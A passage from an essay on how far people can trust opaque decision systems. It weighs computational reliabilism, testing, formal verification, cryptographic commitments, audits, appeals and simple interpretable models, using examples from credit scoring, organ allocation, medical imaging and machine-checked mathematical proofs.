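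Beisbart and Räz think this conclusion is too quick. Interpretability may be valuable in itself and useful for many purposes, as money is. The comparison fits because people save money partly for needs they can't foresee. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) similarly argues that interpretability matters when people can't fully specify what they want, as with fairness, though it accepts that nobody needs to interpret software that sorts letters by postcode. Developers can test for the biases they have thought of. But nobody meant to build gender bias into word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software, and people noticed it only afterwards.

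Krishnan's advice therefore works best when a supervisor can say in advance what might go wrong.

### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Scientists faced this problem with computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, respond with a version of reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso is a reason to expect another one tomorrow only if the machine is reliable. On their view, called computational reliabilism, a researcher can be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, even though she can't follow its steps.

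Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability. The first is verification and validation, which means checking the program against the mathematics it should carry out and its results against measurements. The second is robustness, or agreement between models built in different ways. For example, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one tracking individuals and the other regional populations, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. But the regional one showed 5 to 10 per cent more of the population affected, so the timing deserves more trust than the size. The third source is the past successes and failures of the techniques used. The fourth is expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own.

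Each source must be reliable too. A simulation that needs random numbers is worthless if its random number generator is faulty. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and adds that reliability is more than a good test score. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photos to separate convicted or wanted people from people with no convictions. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with random labels, it did no better than chance. Durán argues that nobody has a good reason to believe that someone is a criminal because of his face, however accurate the network is.

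That seems right, but it makes the theory harder to use. If a score of 0.95 isn't enough, the network has to be ruled out on other grounds, presumably what scientists already know about faces and crime. An official choosing a credit model often has no such settled knowledge. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, also finds computational reliabilism too vague to apply in medicine. One of the theory's definitions requires only that a reliable model be more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a slightly better version of a bad model would qualify.

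*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes the more modest claim that reliability gives people defeasible reasons to act on an output, meaning reasons that new information can override. If the heating allowance computer is right in 95 per cent of cases, the benefits officer has a good reason to accept its refusal until she hears that the man has lost his job.

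### What a good record can hide

Creel accepts that a system's record matters but argues against giving up on transparency. She criticises Humphreys's suggestion to treat some opaque computations as black boxes and improve them by trial and error, but her argument also applies to reliabilism. She worries about artefacts, which are unwanted results caused by a fault in the computation or its data. These can be hard to recognise when scientists have no other way to get the answer. For example, software at the Large Hadron Collider keeps only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. If it threw away every sign of a new particle, physicists could hardly discover this from the collisions it kept.

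In another of Creel's examples, Google researchers generated pictures of what an image-recognition network associated with dumbbells. The pictures included arms, probably because most of the dumbbells in the training photos had someone holding them. She doubts that the researchers would have discovered this from the network's correct answers. Grote describes a more serious case, in which networks diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy, but many relied on things like text on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Test images from the same hospitals would share these quirks, so the networks would still score well on them.

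A reliabilist can reply that better tests would have exposed both faults, such as showing the first network a dumbbell on the floor and the others X-rays from a different hospital. But someone has to think of these tests first, and looking inside the network is one way to do that.

### Changed inputs and invented people

In 2019 Apple's credit card business offered a woman one twentieth of her husband's credit limit. According to INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023), Apple representatives reportedly told her, "I don't know why, but I swear we're not discriminating." They could have checked for discrimination by rerunning her record with only the sex changed. A higher limit would have revealed it, but an unchanged limit would not have ruled it out, because the software might have penalised something more common among women, such as a short credit history in their own name.

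Testers can investigate that by inventing a population of men and women whose records differ in the ways real records do. The results depend on how realistic the invented people are.

Testers can sometimes check a system without knowing the right answer for each case. Nobody knows how long an invented patient would live, but adding a tumour to her record shouldn't increase her predicted survival. Checking this on many invented patients would have exposed the cancer fault in the British liver score.

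A system can pass every test and still make errors in use. If 3,000 randomly chosen cases all pass, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. An agency that decides 10,000 cases a month could still make about ten errors every month. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million cases without a failure.

These figures also apply only to people like those in the sample. Grote discusses the philosopher Alex John London's proposal to evaluate medical AI as we evaluate drugs, preferably in randomised trials, and objects that a model's results transfer less well to new places than a drug's do. One model for detecting a diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training, but in a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images it couldn't grade.

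### Guarantees that cover every case

Developers can rule out some failures before training starts. A credit model is monotonic in income if raising someone's income, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the score. In a linear model, this only requires that the weight on income isn't negative. In a neural network with any number of layers, developers can forbid negative weights on every path from income to the output and use units whose output never falls when their input rises. This guarantees that a higher income won't lower the score, even if nobody knows what any of the units does.

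The guarantee doesn't cover changes to several inputs at once. A woman who moves to a better-paid job earns more but has zero years with her new employer, so her score may fall. The coefficients in the liver formulas had sensible signs too, but a cancer diagnosis moved a patient from one formula to another. A constraint can also be wrong. If developers required predicted health risk to rise with body weight, the model would underestimate the risk of being severely underweight.

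Despite Rice's theorem, formal verification can often prove a property of a particular finished model. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One unit computes x − y and the other y − x, and both replace negative results with zero. The network outputs their sum. Each unit can reach 1, so a verifier that uses only the range of each unit can prove only that the sum is at most 2. The sum never exceeds 1, because at least one unit is always zero.

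The verifier can prove the tighter limit by checking the cases x ≥ y and x < y separately. But each extra unit may double the number of cases, so exact verification of a large network can take too long. A correct verifier that relies on ranges is much faster and won't confirm a property that the network lacks, but it may fail to confirm one that the network has.

### Proof that an agency followed its rule

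Verifying a model helps only if the agency runs that model. Kroll and colleagues, who argued against relying on published source code, suggest using cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. Before making any decisions, the agency combines its rule with a long random number, uses a mathematical function to turn them into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. In practice, nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the agency can't find another rule that produces the same string.

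After each decision, the agency supplies a zero-knowledge proof. Without revealing the rule, the proof lets anyone check that the rule the agency committed to gives this result for this applicant's data. An official who changed the rule for a friend, or rewrote it after a complaint, could not produce a valid proof.

The source code of a visa lottery doesn't show whether the winners really came from the draw. Outsiders could check this if the agency committed to its program and its list of applicants, then took its random numbers from a public draw held afterwards.

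But an agency can apply a bad rule consistently. If Arkansas had committed to its faulty software, the proof would have confirmed that Ethel Jacobs's 35 hours were the software's output.

### Audits and appeals

Outside auditors can look for problems that a developer would rather not find. They may run their own test cases or compare past predictions with what happened. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) considers fining banks for excess defaults and withholding bonuses from managers who hire unequally. But results arrive late, and a regulator can't easily tell whether a risky model or a bad economy caused the defaults. A bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

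Auditors need to see the system as it normally operates. Volkswagen, for example, fitted diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. Grote points out that proposed audits of medical AI look for errors in the model, including those affecting underserved patient groups, but not for errors that arise when doctors use its output.

An appeal can reveal mistakes that no test of the model would find. Babic and colleagues compare reviewing an algorithm's decision to the work of American appeal courts, which look for legal errors and sound reasons and don't try to discover the judge's true motives. That is a good model for reviewing a decision without explaining how a computer reached it. But these courts normally accept the facts as the trial court found them, and a body that hears appeals against automated decisions has to accept new facts.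 Otherwise the man who applied for a heating allowance would lose his appeal, because his file didn't mention that he had lost his job.

An office that relies on appeals to find errors has to wait for people to complain. If it wrongly refuses an allowance to 500 households, and 50 of them appeal and win, 450 errors remain. Households that receive the allowance by mistake are unlikely to appeal. Still, if most of the 50 successful appeals came from people who had just lost their jobs, the office would have good evidence that its formula was at fault.

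### Certainty without understanding

Mathematicians have recently had to work with results that are certain but that nobody understands. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, consists of 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Each step must follow from axioms or earlier steps by fixed logical rules, and a small program called the kernel checks that it does. This check doesn't depend on the proof's overall idea. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. A day after Alpöge announced the proof, the non-profit that develops Lean reported "full confidence" in it.

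Mathematicians have said that they can learn little from such proofs. In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, along with a 166-page manuscript. The problem concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of the University of Oxford says that it has been very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof. "The paper is not written for humans," says Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who thinks it could advance the field after serious rewriting. Another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, says that deeper insight into the problem would probably provide new tools for understanding complicated flows. These could lead to better models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft, but knowing that the proof is correct doesn't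 provide them.

People also have to confirm that the computer checked what they think it checked. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who reads the paper to learn why the result is true may therefore be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

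### When the property is the wrong one

Mathematicians know exactly what the Riemann hypothesis states, although no one has proved it. People who commission a decision system rarely have such a precise statement of what they want, and if they write one down, it may be wrong.

Suppose the NHS had asked for a proof that the liver score always equals the number of days its two models predict a transplant will add within five years. A verifier could have confirmed this for every possible patient, and cryptographic commitments could have shown that each liver went to the patient with the highest score. Younger patients would still have lost out, because the five-year limit was part of the property being verified.

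Babic and colleagues imagine an organ allocation algorithm that is simple, transparent and fair, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. People who understood it would trust it less. They argue that a system needs to be reliable and justifiable, and that people can trust a system that is both without an explanation. A system is justifiable if there are good enough ethical reasons for the way it distributes benefits and harms.

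This rightly makes people argue about what a system should do before anyone proves that the system does it. But the sports car example also shows that it helps to see the rule, because a reader would immediately notice the line about sports cars. An auditor who studied only the overall distribution of organs could easily miss it, since few patients drive such cars.

### Rudin's proposal and the price of simplicity

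For consequential decisions, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would use only models that people can follow, which would avoid many of these difficulties. As Grote describes her position, explanations added to a black box are often unfaithful to it, and black boxes aren't necessarily more accurate than interpretable models. Developers can keep a model interpretable by limiting the number of features, making their effects add up, or requiring that an increase in a feature can only move the output in one direction.

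INSEAD reports a comparison of many models on nearly 100 datasets, in which a more explainable model could replace a less explainable one without losing accuracy 70 per cent of the time. That is a strong reason to try a simple model first. But accuracy fell in the other 30 per cent of cases, and the average is a poor guide to any particular task. Grote notes that nearly all the recent breakthroughs in medical AI came from deep learning, and doubts that very simple models are feasible there. He prefers networks with some interpretable parts, such as one that examines mammograms using the case-based reasoning of radiologists.

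*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* argues that preferring an accurate black box to a less accurate but more interpretable system could harm patients. This is possible if doctors use the interpretable system better. Suppose a black box is right in 92 of 100 cases and a simpler model in 90. If doctors correct one of the black box's eight errors and five of the simpler model's ten, without adding new ones, seven errors remain with the black box and five with the simpler model. But the apartment experiments give no reason to assume that people will catch more errors just because they can read the formula, so a hospital would have to test this with its own doctors.

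Blattner and colleagues make the economic case against requiring simple models. In their analysis, a regulator oversees a lender with somewhat different aims. The regulator can require a model simple enough to control completely, or allow a complex one and control only a short summary of how it uses a few variables. With the simple model, the regulator loses whatever part of the ideal scoring rule a few variables can't express. With the complex model, it loses whatever part of its disagreement with the lender the summary can't express. They prove that the complex model is better for the regulator exactly when the second loss is smaller. This can happen when the ideal rule depends on hundreds of facts but the disagreement concerns only two of them.

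The test used about 300,000 American credit files with 518 variables each. The table shows how much more likely the lender was to approve applicants who didn't belong to an ethnic or racial minority.

| Rule for the lender | Gap in approval rates, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any model | 4.5 |
| Simple model only | 3.5 |
| Complex model, with controls on a summary of its general behaviour | 0.9 |
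| Complex model, with controls on a summary aimed at group differences | Close to 0 |

The simple model was also considerably worse at predicting who would repay, so making the lender use it would have reduced accuracy and left most of the gap.

This is a useful warning against assuming that a simple model is fair. It counts less against Rudin's proposal, because the simple model was a linear regression on a few variables and her proposal allows more flexible models. The regulator also has to know where its aims differ from the lender's to choose the right summary. A summary designed to show differences between ethnic groups might well miss a penalty for disabled applicants.

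Simple models need testing too. The liver score consisted of ordinary regressions, and Grote points out that a change in the patients or the equipment can make any statistical model less accurate. But simple models are usually much easier to test. One subtraction proves a limit on the SCHUFA score for every possible record, while a similar proof for a large network may be infeasible. Ease of testing may be a better argument for simple models than the hope that supervisors will understand them. In the apartment experiments, the visible formula was more useful to the researchers testing the model than to the participants.
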